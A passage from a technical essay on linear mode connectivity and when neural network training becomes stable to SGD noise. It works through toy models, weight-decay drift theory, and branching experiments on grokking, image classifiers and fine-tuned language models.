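$$Z = p(1-p') + p'(1-p) + pp'\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}.$$

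The first two terms cover cases where exactly one network is right, and the third covers cases where both are wrong in different ways. Two unrelated classifiers with 8% error on ten categories would disagree on about 15% of examples, so a pair that disagrees on 7.6% has a distance of about 0.5. Siblings in the same region were closer than siblings in different regions, but their distance was still well above zero. The distance also kept shrinking as the branch point moved later. These siblings trained at a constant learning rate until the distances had stabilized, so a lack of training time doesn't explain the trend.

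The shrinking distance conflicts with the results of Frankle and colleagues, who found that the number of test images on which full-size siblings disagreed hardly varied with the branch point. Dividing by $Z$ can't explain the conflict, because $Z$ barely changes when all siblings end with similar accuracy. Their pruned networks do fit the pattern, however. Siblings of a pruned ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images when they branched at initialization, and on about 350 when they branched at step 1,000. Their error rates were 11% and 8.5% respectively, so these counts correspond to function-space distances of roughly 0.53 and 0.22. It is unclear why the full-size networks behaved differently in the two studies.

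In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) started two copies of a network from the same initial weights and trained them on different halves of the data, mostly keeping the other sources of randomness the same. Pairs that ended in the same linearly connected region made the same mistakes more often than pairs that ended in different regions, which agrees with the smaller distance within one region. Measuring barriers only in loss can mislead, because in some cases the loss barrier was fairly small but accuracy along the line still dropped by up to 15%.

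### How large a disturbance a network withstands

"Stable to SGD noise" only describes how a network responds to disturbances about as large as ordinary training noise. Kwok and colleagues used their single disturbances to test how smaller and larger ones affect a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

At initialization, a disturbance of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier at the end of training. The same disturbance had much less effect when applied roughly 125 steps later, 0.5% of the way through training. The learning rate was still ramping up then and reached its full value after 2% of training. Stability kept increasing long after the network had become stable to ordinary noise. By halfway through training, it took a disturbance of about 10% of the size of the initial weights to cause a barrier.

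So the outcome doesn't become fixed at any single step. A network that reliably ends in one region under ordinary training noise can still end in another after a stronger disturbance, and how strong it has to be depends on when it comes. Kwok and colleagues also found that direction matters later in training, when networks were more stable to Gaussian noise, which spreads evenly over directions, than to the gradient of an extra batch. They caution that findings about training noise may not carry over to other kinds of disturbance. Their caution applies to Lin and Wang's pulses of weight decay, for example.

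### What brings stability forward or delays it

Pruning can make a network stable much earlier in training. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, removed its smallest weights, set the remaining ones back to their values at step k, and trained the smaller network again. ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 5 instead of 18, and Inception-v3 at epoch 6 instead of 28. At these extreme levels of pruning, the smaller networks matched the accuracy of the full ones only when they were stable. Full-size siblings that branch at initialization reach good accuracy despite the barrier between them, so instability in a full-size network isn't a sign that training is going badly.

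The optimizer also has a large effect. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues trained siblings from initialization, so their results show which networks are stable from the start. They trained eight-layer linear networks, which have no nonlinearity such as ReLU between layers, on MNIST at a moderate learning rate. The barrier in test error was 0.06 percentage points with SGD and 74 with Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Adam at a high learning rate gave a barrier of 2.9 points, which fell to 0.2 when the learning rate was raised gradually over the first 5% of training.

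They also found that convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, had larger barriers than layers with separate weights for each position. An attention layer was less stable as well, although it stayed connected at a low learning rate. Harder datasets raised the barriers further. The transformers used to study grokking and induction heads normally have attention layers and are trained with Adam, so they may well become stable later in training than convolutional image classifiers do.

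The evidence on weight decay and batch size is contradictory:

- Kwok and colleagues state in their main text that larger batches make training more stable and that weight decay makes it less stable. Their appendix, which discusses the same ResNet-20 experiments, has both effects the other way round.
- Altıntaş and colleagues found that neither had a significant effect in the small networks they tested.
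- Hepburn and colleagues found that larger batches and lower learning rates generally favor connectivity. They explain this by the amount of SGD noise, which grows with the learning rate and with the ratio of the dataset's size to the batch size.

Where the studies overlap, they agree that Adam raises barriers and that a longer warm-up lowers them. Kwok and colleagues combined a tenfold longer warm-up with a wider, shallower network, but disturbances at initialization still produced a barrier. The effect of weight decay is uncertain, which is a problem for the many grokking experiments that depend on it. In those experiments, the point at which a network becomes stable has to be measured by branching the grokking run itself.

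### Language models

Kwok and colleagues found that vision models pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another mostly became more stable the longer they were pretrained. When they pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 from a late checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% of the initial weight size gave training loss barriers of 0.00. Going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the barriers were at most 0.01. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining was about as unstable as training from scratch.

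More pretraining did not consistently make language models more stable. Juneja and colleagues had found in 2023 that training noise can send fine-tuned language models to different regions. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model MultiBERT on five language tasks, starting from its public pretraining checkpoints at steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000. Earlier disturbances led to higher barriers, as with the vision models. But on two of the tasks, QNLI and RTE, which involve judging whether one piece of text answers or implies another, fine-tuning from the final checkpoint gave the highest barriers.

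| Pretraining steps | QNLI accuracy before fine-tuning | QNLI accuracy after | RTE accuracy before fine-tuning | RTE accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 54% | 84% | 53% | 64% |
| 200,000 | 52% | 89% | 53% | 64% |
| 2,000,000 | 44% | 91% | 47% | 66% |

The least stable checkpoint also performed best after fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues speculate that the model had overfitted its pretraining text and become brittle, and point to the final checkpoint's lower accuracy before fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because both tasks have two possible answers, and all the accuracies before fine-tuning are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The losses before fine-tuning, between 0.70 and 0.75, are also close to the 0.69 that comes from giving both answers equal probability.

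The result does not seem to be specific to MultiBERT. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion weights, for 5,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They started from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, the first of which is only about 1,000 steps into a run of roughly 740,000. Starting from later checkpoints again gave higher barriers. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar pattern in vision transformers, which process images. A model given additional training on ImageNet before the experiment had barriers about ten times as high as a model of the same size without it. Each of these fine-tuning results averages only two runs.

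All of these language-model experiments switch to a new task at the branch point, so they measure how reliably a pretrained model settles into one region of the new task's loss. They do not measure whether the pretraining run had already settled into one region of the pretraining loss. That would require branching the pretraining run and continuing each copy on the same kind of text with a different data order. Kwok and colleagues did not do this, so their results do not identify a step after which pretraining MultiBERT or OLMo is stable to SGD noise, and they do not rule out that it becomes stable very early, as training does in the CIFAR-10 networks.

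Low barriers between finished language models also don't show when, or whether, training became stable to noise. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports near-zero barriers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for language models with 160 million weights, and small barriers for models with billions. But these models were trained independently, without a shared checkpoint. The method also adjusts both models with transformations that leave their outputs unchanged, chosen to minimize the loss along the line between them. A low barrier after this search shows only that the two models can be lined up.

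## What early stability implies about a change that comes later

Whether a checkpoint is stable to SGD noise depends on both the step k at which the siblings branch and the step T at which researchers stop training them and interpolate between their weights. Researchers usually report only k. Let S(k, T) mean that siblings that branch at step k and train under different noise are linearly connected at step T. Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 becomes stable at step 2,000. They trained the network for 63,000 steps and measured the barrier at the end, so their finding is S(2000, 63000).

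S(k, k) is always true, since two copies that haven't trained yet are identical. A barrier takes time to develop, and its size is also limited by how well the siblings perform. A mixture of two networks can't do worse than random guessing, so siblings that are still close to guessing leave almost no room for a barrier. When siblings branched at initialization, Frankle and colleagues saw the error barrier grow as the siblings improved.

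S(k, T) can change in either direction as T grows. The pruned VGG-16 that branched at step 1,000 had a barrier partway through training and none at the end. Siblings could also stay connected for a long time and then separate.

The effect of moving the branch point is easier to predict. A run that branches from the parent at step 3,000 is the same as one that branches at step 2,000 and happens to get the same noise as the parent for the next 1,000 steps. So if every possible pair of siblings from step 2,000 is connected at T, every pair from step 3,000 is too. Experiments check only a few pairs, so we can expect this but not guarantee it.

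The commitment step for T is the earliest branch point such that siblings branched there or at any later point are connected at T. It can differ between values of T, so a claim about early commitment is about one particular T.

Suppose a network goes through a transition after the branch point. If T comes after the transition and S(k, T) is true, SGD noise did not leave the siblings in different regions. If T comes before the transition, S(k, T) implies nothing about how the transition will affect the siblings. For any T, S(k, T) compares siblings only with each other, so it does not imply that the checkpoint at k is connected to its own descendants. Networks with two or three weights are enough to show that neither implication holds in general.

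### Siblings that separate only at the transition

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates training near zero loss with the two-weight function $(y-x^2)^2$, which is zero along a parabola. Turning the parabola upside down gives

$$L(x,y) = (y - 1 + x^2)^2,$$

which is zero wherever $y = 1 - x^2$. Weight decay pulls a network towards the origin, and the loss keeps it on the curve, so it slides towards the points of the curve nearest the origin. There are two of these, at about (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5). The top of the parabola, (0, 1), is further away than either, and a network there sits like a ball on a ridge.

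Two siblings start at the top, and a small disturbance moves one to $x = 0.001$ and the other to $x = -0.001$. Each slides down its own side, slowly at first. When they are at $x$ and $-x$, their midpoint is $(0, 1-x^2)$, where the loss is $x^4$. In the table, time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so $1/\lambda$ is 1,000 steps with the common grokking settings.

| Time since branching | Positions of the siblings | Barrier between them |
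|---|---|---|
| $4.6/\lambda$ | $x = \pm 0.1$ | 0.0001 |
| $7.3/\lambda$ | $x = \pm 0.5$ | 0.06 |
| $8.3/\lambda$ | $x = \pm 0.6$ | 0.13 |
| Very long | $x = \pm 0.71$ | 0.25 |

An experimenter who stopped at $4.6/\lambda$ would call the starting point stable. Both siblings have zero training loss throughout, so the training curve would not show the later change either.

### Siblings that move together

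The other gap needs only a network that multiplies its input by one weight, $x$, and then by another, $y$. Train it on a single example, with input 1 and target 1, so that the loss is $(xy-1)^2$. The zero-loss set is the curve $xy = 1$. A parent at (4, 0.25) fits its example perfectly. With very small weight decay $\lambda$, the weights change as

$$\dot x = -2(xy-1)\,y - \lambda x, \qquad \dot y = -2(xy-1)\,x - \lambda y.$$

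Multiply the first equation by $2x$ and the second by $2y$, then subtract. The loss terms cancel, leaving

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(x^2-y^2) = -2\lambda\,(x^2-y^2).$$

The difference between the squares, $x^2-y^2$, therefore shrinks towards zero at a fixed rate, while the loss keeps $xy$ very close to 1. The network ends up at (1, 1), the only positive point with $x = y$ and $xy = 1$. Siblings that begin with slightly different weights end up there too, because the gap between their values of $x^2-y^2$ shrinks by a factor of about 400 in a time of $3/\lambda$, and the barrier between them disappears.

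The straight line from the parent to (1, 1) passes through points where

$$xy = (4-3\alpha)(0.25+0.75\alpha) = 1 + 2.25\,\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

At the midpoint the product is 1.5625, so the loss is $0.5625^2 \approx 0.32$. Both ends have zero loss, and the two barrier formulas agree. The barrier builds up as the descendant moves away:

| Time since branching | Descendant's $x$ | Barrier to the parent |
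|---|---|---|
| $0.3/\lambda$ | 3 | 0.0004 |
| $0.7/\lambda$ | 2 | 0.016 |
| $1.1/\lambda$ | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| $3.0/\lambda$ | 1.01 | 0.31 |

Every sibling leaves the parent's linearly connected region, and S(k, T) is true the whole time.

However, this network never changes what it computes. Its output is the input times $xy$, and $xy$ is 1 at both (4, 0.25) and (1, 1). The barrier comes entirely from the rescaling symmetry, so a network can leave its region without any change in behavior.

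Musat gives an example of the reverse. A network with two weights, $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trains on the single sum 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), it fits the sum within about ten steps by moving to roughly (0, 2), where its output is twice the second number. Weight decay then takes a few hundred steps to move it to (1, 1), which is ordinary addition, and the test loss on random inputs with unit variance falls from 2 to 0. This is a small example of grokking, but the zero-loss set is the straight line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, so interpolating between the memorizing network and the generalizing one never raises the training loss.

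Multiplying the output of Musat's network by a third weight, $u$, combines the two examples. Suppose the parent has $u = 0.5$ and $w = (0, 4)$, so it again doubles the second number. Weight decay moves the parent, and any slightly disturbed sibling, to $u \approx 1.19$ and $w \approx (0.84, 0.84)$, which adds correctly. The network learns to generalize, the siblings end at the same weights, and the training loss at the midpoint between parent and descendant is 0.16.

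Most of that barrier also comes from rescaling. Rescaling the parent before interpolating so that $u$ and $w$ have equal size leaves its outputs unchanged and lowers the barrier to 0.0002. In a real network, a barrier between a checkpoint and its descendant could have the same cause, so it makes sense to balance the scale of incoming and outgoing weights before interpolating and to report the barrier with and without balancing.

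### A proof that small weight decay produces this drift

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the slow drift in these examples happens for a broad class of losses. They study gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps and no randomness:

$$\dot w = -\nabla F(w) - \lambda w,$$

where $F$ is the training loss. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the run divides into two phases. Over any fixed stretch of time, it follows the path it would have taken without weight decay, which leads to a set $M$ of minima. Over times of order $1/\lambda$, it moves along $M$ in the direction that reduces the size of the weights fastest. If this movement converges to a strict local minimum of the size on $M$, the run ends arbitrarily close to that point for small enough $\lambda$.

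The $xy$ network meets the conditions. The curvature across the curve $xy = 1$ is $2(x^2+y^2)$, which is at least 4. The point on the curve nearest the origin is (1, 1). The parent would stay at (4, 0.25) without weight decay, but any small amount moves it to near (1, 1), and a smaller amount only makes it take longer.

The stronger conclusion fails at the top of the inverted parabola. The size of the weights is stationary there, but it is a maximum along the curve rather than a minimum. Boursier and colleagues prove only that a run can end near such a point. A tiny disturbance then determines which way the network goes.

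$M$ is connected, and a network that drifts along it crosses no loss barrier, so in the everyday sense it stays in one valley. Linear connection is a stricter requirement, because the straight line between two points in a curved valley can pass through regions of higher loss.

The largest demonstration by Boursier and colleagues is a matrix version of the $xy$ network. They hid half the entries of a simple (rank-3) 20-by-20 matrix and trained two matrices whose product had to match the visible half. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the training loss was close to zero by time 1. The product's values for the hidden entries began to approach the true ones at about time 100, and by time 10,000 the product matched the true matrix.

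Several limits matter for grokking experiments:

- The proof assumes that, without weight decay, the weights would stay bounded. That excludes classifiers that fit their examples perfectly, because their loss can always fall a little further if the weights grow. Most grokking experiments on modular addition train such classifiers.
- It covers the movement of the weights and makes no promise that test loss improves.
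- It has no SGD noise in it, so it doesn't establish S(k, T) for any real training recipe.

Musat independently proved a similar result for squared-error losses and checked it on small two-layer networks learning modular addition. The weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely while the networks were grokking. But the norm does not always shrink during the plateau. In Lin and Wang's parity task, where the network decides whether two integers are both even or both odd, the norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout.

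### What each outcome predicts

An experimenter who interpolates after the transition, using training loss, would find one of these patterns:

| What happens at the transition | Barrier between siblings | Barrier from parent to descendant | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network stays in one region | About zero | About zero | Musat's adding network: 0 and 0 |
| All siblings move to a new region together | About zero | Above zero | Adding network with a third weight: 0 and 0.16 |
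| The siblings split | Above zero | Zero or above | Inverted parabola: 0.25 and 0.016 |

S(k, T) is true in both of the top rows, so only the comparison with the parent can tell them apart.

With a tolerance of 0.02, the parent on the parabola is linearly connected to each sibling, but the siblings aren't connected to each other. Linear connection therefore isn't transitive, so it doesn't divide weight space into regions with each network in exactly one.

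### From "stable early" to "no late change of region"

Image classifiers become stable to SGD noise early in training, but this doesn't show that a later transition keeps a network in the same region, mainly because stability is measured between siblings and not between a sibling and the checkpoint they started from. Weight decay, the learning-rate schedule and the training set push every sibling in the same direction. Comparing siblings with one another cancels this shared movement, so it measures only the effect of noise and would miss a move to another region that they all made together.

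Fort and colleagues offer separate support for this step. In a bowl with curvature $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta h$, so when $\eta h$ exceeds 2, the network overshoots further with each step. They found that after the chaotic phase, the learning rate was small enough for the loss to keep falling within the network's local bowl, and they took this as evidence that the network does not leave the basin.

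That rules out jumping over a valley wall, but a network can also leave by moving along the valley floor. In the $xy$ example, the curvature across the valley falls from 32 to 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, $\eta h$ falls from 0.32 to 0.04, but the loss barrier between the network and its parent still reaches 0.32.

Evidence from real networks is mixed. In ordinary training, error falls steadily between two points of one run, which suggests there is no barrier. But Kwok and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vlaar and Frankle in which pretraining on random data raised the barriers between two points of a run, while pretraining on related data lowered them. It is still unknown whether a memorizing network on the grokking plateau behaves like one pretrained on random data.

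The time horizon is also a problem. The image-classifier experiments ended when the classifiers had stopped improving, and those runs had no known transition after T. A sibling experiment on the best-known grokking curve from Power and colleagues would have ended on the plateau if it had stopped at step 63,000. Kwok and colleagues tracked barriers over training after a single disturbance and found that they kept growing, though not exponentially. Shapira's late-branching siblings stayed connected with further training, which is somewhat reassuring, but those runs were also short.

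Even at a suitable T, "connected" means only that the trained pairs are connected within a tolerance. Frankle and colleagues would count an average error barrier of just under 2 percentage points as stable, but that average could come from one of their nine pairs at 17 points and eight at zero. If one run in ten went to a different region, three siblings from the same checkpoint would still all go to the usual one 73% of the time, so a rare split at a transition is easy to miss.

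A tolerance can also hide a large change made in small steps. On the curve $xy = 1$, consider checkpoints at $x$ = 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. No barrier between neighbors exceeds 0.002, but the barrier between the first and the last is 0.32. An experimenter who compared each checkpoint only with the next would conclude that nothing had happened. It's better to compare all later checkpoints with one fixed checkpoint from the plateau.

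Stability to SGD noise also doesn't guarantee stability to other disturbances, such as a change of weight decay or a switch of training data. In full-batch training, which Lin and Wang used for all three of their main tasks, a new data order changes nothing, so S(k, T) is true for every k and T, including k = 0, and carries no information about the loss surface.

The choice between training and test loss matters more for the barrier between parent and descendant than for the barrier between siblings. In the adding network with a third weight, the parent-descendant barrier in training loss is 0.16 by either formula. In test loss, $B_{\text{line}}$ is about 0.6 and $B_{\text{mean}}$ is about 1.1, nearly all of it from the gap between the endpoints. Training loss shows whether the network left a low-loss region. Test loss also reflects the change in the network's behavior, which is already visible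 in the accuracy curve.

Finally, the argument assumes that networks with late transitions resemble image classifiers, but grokking runs usually depend on strong weight decay. Two of the seven training recipes that Fort and colleagues list use no weight decay, so the drift in the $xy$ example could not occur in them.

### The best reply for early commitment

Even if all this is true, there is still a good case for early commitment, because Frankle and colleagues originally claimed only that noise no longer affects which region a network ends training in. The network may not have reached that region yet, so a visible jump may be what moves it there, even though the region was determined much earlier.

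The inverted parabola shows how this could work. Suppose the parent has already slipped to $x = 0.01$ when its siblings branch, and each sibling is disturbed by up to 0.001 in either direction. All of them end on the right-hand side, but they take about $6/\lambda$ longer to reach $x = 0.6$, or 6,000 steps at the common grokking settings. Their training loss is zero throughout. An observer would see a long quiet period and then a large movement, although its direction was settled before the quiet period had properly begun.

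Real plateaus contain hidden progress, such as the steadily growing frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Lin and Wang found that barriers between pulsed and unpulsed runs collapsed before test accuracy rose above chance. Both results fit the idea that a network spends the plateau developing a solution that was already determined, though neither compares a plateau checkpoint with a later checkpoint from the same run.

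If the reply is correct, the commitment step for a T after the jump should fall well before the jump. Branching can test this. If sibling runs that branch late in the plateau still end in different regions, the final region was not determined early.

The opposite result needs more care, because siblings that always end together may have had no other region to end in. In the $xy$ network, every positive starting point leads to (1, 1), so S(k, T) is true from the first step for any late T, and no particular k marks when the outcome was determined. To show that a network's region was determined during training, an experimenter also has to find an earlier branch point from which the siblings separate.

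## Branching runs during the plateau before grokking

If the outcome of grokking is settled before test accuracy jumps, siblings that branch late in the plateau should end up linearly connected, while siblings that branch earlier may not. Lin and Wang come closest to testing this. They branched 70 runs at a total of 23,926 points and trained 239,260 copies. The copies differ by a brief change in weight decay rather than by SGD noise, so the experiment tests the related claim that small perturbations stop affecting where a network ends up well before it generalizes.

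### Three tasks and a short change in weight decay

In the parity-match task, the network decides whether two integers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. In sparse parity, it sees 50 bits and decides whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd, without being told which three matter. The remaining task is addition modulo 67, where the table includes only one of each mirrored pair, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. The two parity tasks use networks with four hidden layers of 128 units each. The addition network has a single layer of 128 units between learned representations of the numbers.

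| | Parity match | Sparse parity | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 304, of which 267 distinct | 550 | 570 |
| Normal weight decay | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Largest change, relative to normal | 5% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Parent runs | 30 | 24 | 16 |
| Branch points | 8,119 | 8,975 | 6,832 |
| Branches | 81,190 | 89,750 | 68,320 |

For each parent run, Lin and Wang made ten copies of the complete training state every 25 epochs, starting when training accuracy first reached 100%. They raised weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 in five of the copies and lowered it by the same amounts in the other five. After 500 epochs, they restored the normal weight decay and continued training. They compared each copy with the baseline, the parent run continued without any change. They stopped branching 1,000 epochs before the baseline reached 95% test accuracy.

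These pulses are mild. All three tasks use full-batch training with a learning rate of 0.001, so a pulse lasts 500 updates. If the gradient doesn't counteract it, the strongest pulse shrinks a weight by about 12% more than usual, and the weakest by 2.5%.

### Delays that become orderly

To measure the effect of a pulse, Lin and Wang recorded when each branch first reached a given test accuracy and subtracted the time at which the baseline reached it:

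$$\Delta T = T_{\text{branch}} - T_{\text{baseline}}.$$

A $\Delta T$ of −40 means that the pulse brought generalization forward by 40 epochs.

In the main parity-match example, the network fitted its training set at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,625. Weight-decay pulses before about epoch 5,000 changed when the network generalized, but the change did not depend consistently on the pulse's direction or strength. Starting between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, more weight decay consistently led to earlier generalization, less led to later generalization, and stronger pulses had larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared, and the baseline would not reach 90% for roughly another 4,000 epochs.

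Lin and Wang call this a dose ordering, and they measured it by how closely the five shifts in one direction follow a straight line when plotted against pulse strength. Their starting point is $R^2$, the squared correlation between strength and shift, which is 1 for a perfect line. Five points in random order also give an $R^2$ above zero, by 1/4 on average, so they corrected for this:

$$R^2_{\text{corr}} = \frac{R^2 - 1/4}{1 - 1/4}.$$

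For example, an $R^2$ of 0.7 becomes 0.6, and shifts no more orderly than chance score about zero. Over the 30 parity-match runs, the average score rose during the plateau and approached 1 near its end. The other two tasks show the same change from disorder to order, on different time scales.

Because the score squares the correlation, it would also be 1 if the delay in generalization grew linearly with the increase in weight decay. Lin and Wang therefore needed the maps of individual shifts, which they provide for all 70 runs, to show that more weight decay speeds up generalization.

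In parity match, the overall size of the weights barely changed during the plateau, and its small changes were unrelated to those in the score (the median rank correlation was −0.03). This is evidence against a slow change in weight size as the cause of the ordering, an otherwise plausible explanation.

The theory of slow drift from the previous section fits better. If the speed of the drift is proportional to weight decay, a pulse that adds $\Delta\lambda$ to the normal value $\lambda_0$ for $\tau$ epochs should put the network ahead by about $\tau\,\Delta\lambda/\lambda_0$ epochs, so

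$$\Delta T \approx -\tau\,\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\lambda_0}.$$

For the strongest pulse, this predicts a shift of 25 epochs in parity match, 63 in modular addition and 83 in sparse parity. The prediction is a straight line, as observed late in the plateau, but comparing slopes would be a much sharper test. Lin and Wang measured how straight the responses are but did not compare their slopes with such a prediction. If the real shifts were ten times larger, simple drift along a valley would not fully explain them.

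The ordering also appears before other signs of progress. Lin and Wang examined four parity-match runs with two kinds of measurement that had revealed hidden progress in other tasks. One isolates the part of the network's output that follows the parity rule and checks whether that part alone can answer the test examples. Its performance began to improve only about 50 epochs before the full network's did. The response to pulses therefore became predictable before these measurements detected the solution.

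### Barriers that disappear before generalization

The timing results show only that a pulse changes when a run generalizes. To find out whether it also changes the solution, Lin and Wang measured the test-loss barrier between the baseline and each branch, taking each run at the point where it first reached 95% test accuracy.

Early pulses often left a barrier. With later pulses, the barrier fell towards zero, but the ordered effect on timing remained. In parity match, the barrier fell rapidly around the time the responses became ordered, and it stayed larger after stronger pulses. In modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the ordering appeared. So the two changes don't always coincide, and an ordered response can't replace measuring the barrier.

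Lin and Wang call the combination "canalization", a term the biologist Conrad Waddington introduced in 1942 for how developing organisms become harder to divert from their course. He pictured a ball rolling down a valley that gets deeper and narrower. A push can send the ball into another valley early on, but later it can only change when the ball arrives.

In the parity-match example, pulses stopped separating the solutions roughly halfway between fitting the training set and generalizing. This supports part of the case for early commitment, because the change came thousands of epochs before the network generalized, but it also came thousands of epochs after the network had memorized its examples. The image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues branched became stable to SGD noise after 1.5–20% of training, while the parity-match network took about half of its 10,000 epochs to become insensitive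 to pulses. The comparison is loose, because SGD noise and pulses are different kinds of disturbance.

### The same experiment with an $\ell_1$ penalty

Lin and Wang repeated the experiment, replacing weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They took the set-up from *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), which reports that networks can generalize under such a penalty even while the ordinary (Euclidean) norm of their weights rises. They trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, in batches of 2,048 examples. The pulses lasted 500 updates and changed the strength of the penalty by 15–75%, a much larger relative change than in the other three tasks.

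At first, a stronger penalty sped up generalization and a weaker one delayed it, but the size of the effect was not ordered by the strength of the penalty. That ordering appeared only later, closer to the rise in test accuracy.

Early pulses left barriers mainly in training loss, possibly because the branches share the rule for addition but have memorized their training examples in different ways. Averaging the branches would then keep the rule but damage the memorized parts, raising the loss much more on training examples than on unseen ones. Lin and Wang don't test this. If this explanation is right, branches in the three main tasks could also differ even where the test-loss barrier is near zero, and Lin and Wang report only test-loss barriers for those tasks.

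### How much this says about early commitment

Lin and Wang used full-batch training for the three main tasks, so their results do not establish stability to SGD noise. The $\ell_1$ experiment used random batches, but its branches, like those in the other tasks, restart from the saved data-sampling state, so they presumably train on the same batches as the baseline.

A pulse of weight decay also pushes the network in a particular direction, because it acts on each weight in proportion to its size. Late in the plateau, weight decay may already be moving the network along its valley. Strengthening or weakening it would then change the network's speed but not its path, which is what Lin and Wang observed. Noise from random batches pushes the network in many other directions, including across the valley. A grokking network could therefore be insensitive to late pulses of weight decay but still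 sensitive to late noise. The direction of a push also mattered late in training for the image classifiers of Kwok and colleagues.

The choice of runs limits the conclusion too. Of 1,000 parity-match runs, only 177 finished with at least 95% test accuracy within 10,000 epochs. Lin and Wang also required a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs and a rise from 55% to 75% test accuracy in under 1,000 epochs, which left 105 runs, and they used the first 30. For sparse parity they added the condition that test accuracy must not fall back after passing 60%, and kept 24 of 508 runs. They needed these conditions so that each run had one clear time of generalization, but the selected runs are unusual. Perturbing such a run early may simply make it behave like a typical one, and most parity-match runs don't generalize within 10,000 epochs.

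This worry applies least to modular addition, because Lin and Wang used its first 16 runs without any selection, and the pattern was very consistent across them. But in these runs the barriers were also low well before the responses became ordered. The runs are therefore good evidence that late pulses don't separate the solutions, but weaker evidence that a network switches from many possible outcomes to one during the plateau.

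The barrier maps also leave blanks for branches that never reached 95%, because these have no checkpoint to compare. Lin and Wang trained every branch for up to 40,000 epochs, but in some parity-match runs many still had not generalized. A pair in which one network generalizes and the other doesn't is arguably the most important kind of split. If many of the missing branches come from pulses at a particular stage, early or late, the maps understate how sensitive the network was at that stage. Comparing training-loss barriers at a fixed final epoch would include these branches.

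Late branches may also have smaller barriers simply because they had less time to separate. In the parity-match example, the earliest pulse ended about 8,750 epochs before the baseline reached 95%, and the latest ended only about 500 epochs before. Frankle and colleagues equalized the training time. Lin and Wang instead compared pulses that started only 500 epochs apart, in three parity-match runs. One set of pulses started when the responses first became ordered, by a strict definition that required consistent order in both directions and at four levels of test accuracy. The other set started 500 epochs earlier. Every 50 epochs, Lin and Wang computed the direction in which each network was moving. They plotted these directions in two dimensions, using the two components that captured the most variation.

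In these plots, the branches with earlier pulses clearly departed from the baseline, while those with later pulses largely overlapped with it for several thousand epochs. Both groups had similar amounts of time to diverge, so a lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference in these runs. This evidence is limited because a two-dimensional plot can hide separation in other dimensions, and directions don't show how far apart the networks are.

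Lin and Wang also compared each branch only with the baseline, so they could have missed a split between branches like the one on the inverted parabola. The most informative comparison would be between the branch with the strongest increase and the branch with the strongest decrease. They also made their comparison at the moment of generalization, and barriers could still change after that.

### Other disturbances before grokking

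A short search of arXiv found no experiment that branches siblings under fresh data order both before and after grokking and then interpolates between them, though one may exist elsewhere. Several studies disturb a run before grokking in other ways, but they report whether and when it generalized, not whether a barrier separates the resulting networks. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) looks for low-loss paths between grokked transformers, but the transformers come from separate initializations and the paths are curved. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from linear connectivity between siblings.

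In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) took a small transformer (11,856 weights) already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on addition modulo 10. The runs in each pair had the same initial weights, training examples and batch order, and differed only in whether the processor used one thread or four. The number of threads changes the order in which the processor adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them, which is perhaps the smallest disturbance possible. In effect, the runs are siblings that branch before the first step on the new task.

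In 49 of 300 pairs, only one of the two runs generalized, which Ootani defines as reaching 70% accuracy on unseen sums at some point. The overall rate hardly changed, with 74 runs generalizing on one thread and 81 on four. Ootani got a similar result when he ran 100 pairs on a processor and on a graphics card. The two runs disagreed in 19 pairs, but 86 runs generalized on one device and 85 on the other. He also checked that runs with four and sixteen threads ended with identical weights, so the set-up was reproducible when the arithmetic was the same.

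Ordinary SGD noise is much larger than rounding error, so siblings branched at the first step would presumably disagree at least as often. An experimenter who runs a single pair might conclude that using one thread prevents grokking, or that using one thread causes it. But the result has limited bearing on the plateau, because training accuracy in these runs was never more than a few tenths ahead of test accuracy, so there was hardly a plateau to branch from. Ootani infers that the generalizing basin is shallow, but did not measure the loss around the solutions or between them.

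Disturbances closer to grokking often change its timing. *ILDR* (2026) changed the training settings of three runs shortly before they would have grokked. Tripling weight decay brought grokking forward by 300 to 800 steps. With weight decay reduced to a tenth, grokking took until about step 16,300 on average, 2.9 times as long as normal. These results agree with those from Lin and Wang's late pulses, although the changes here are far larger. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth prevented grokking in two of the three runs.

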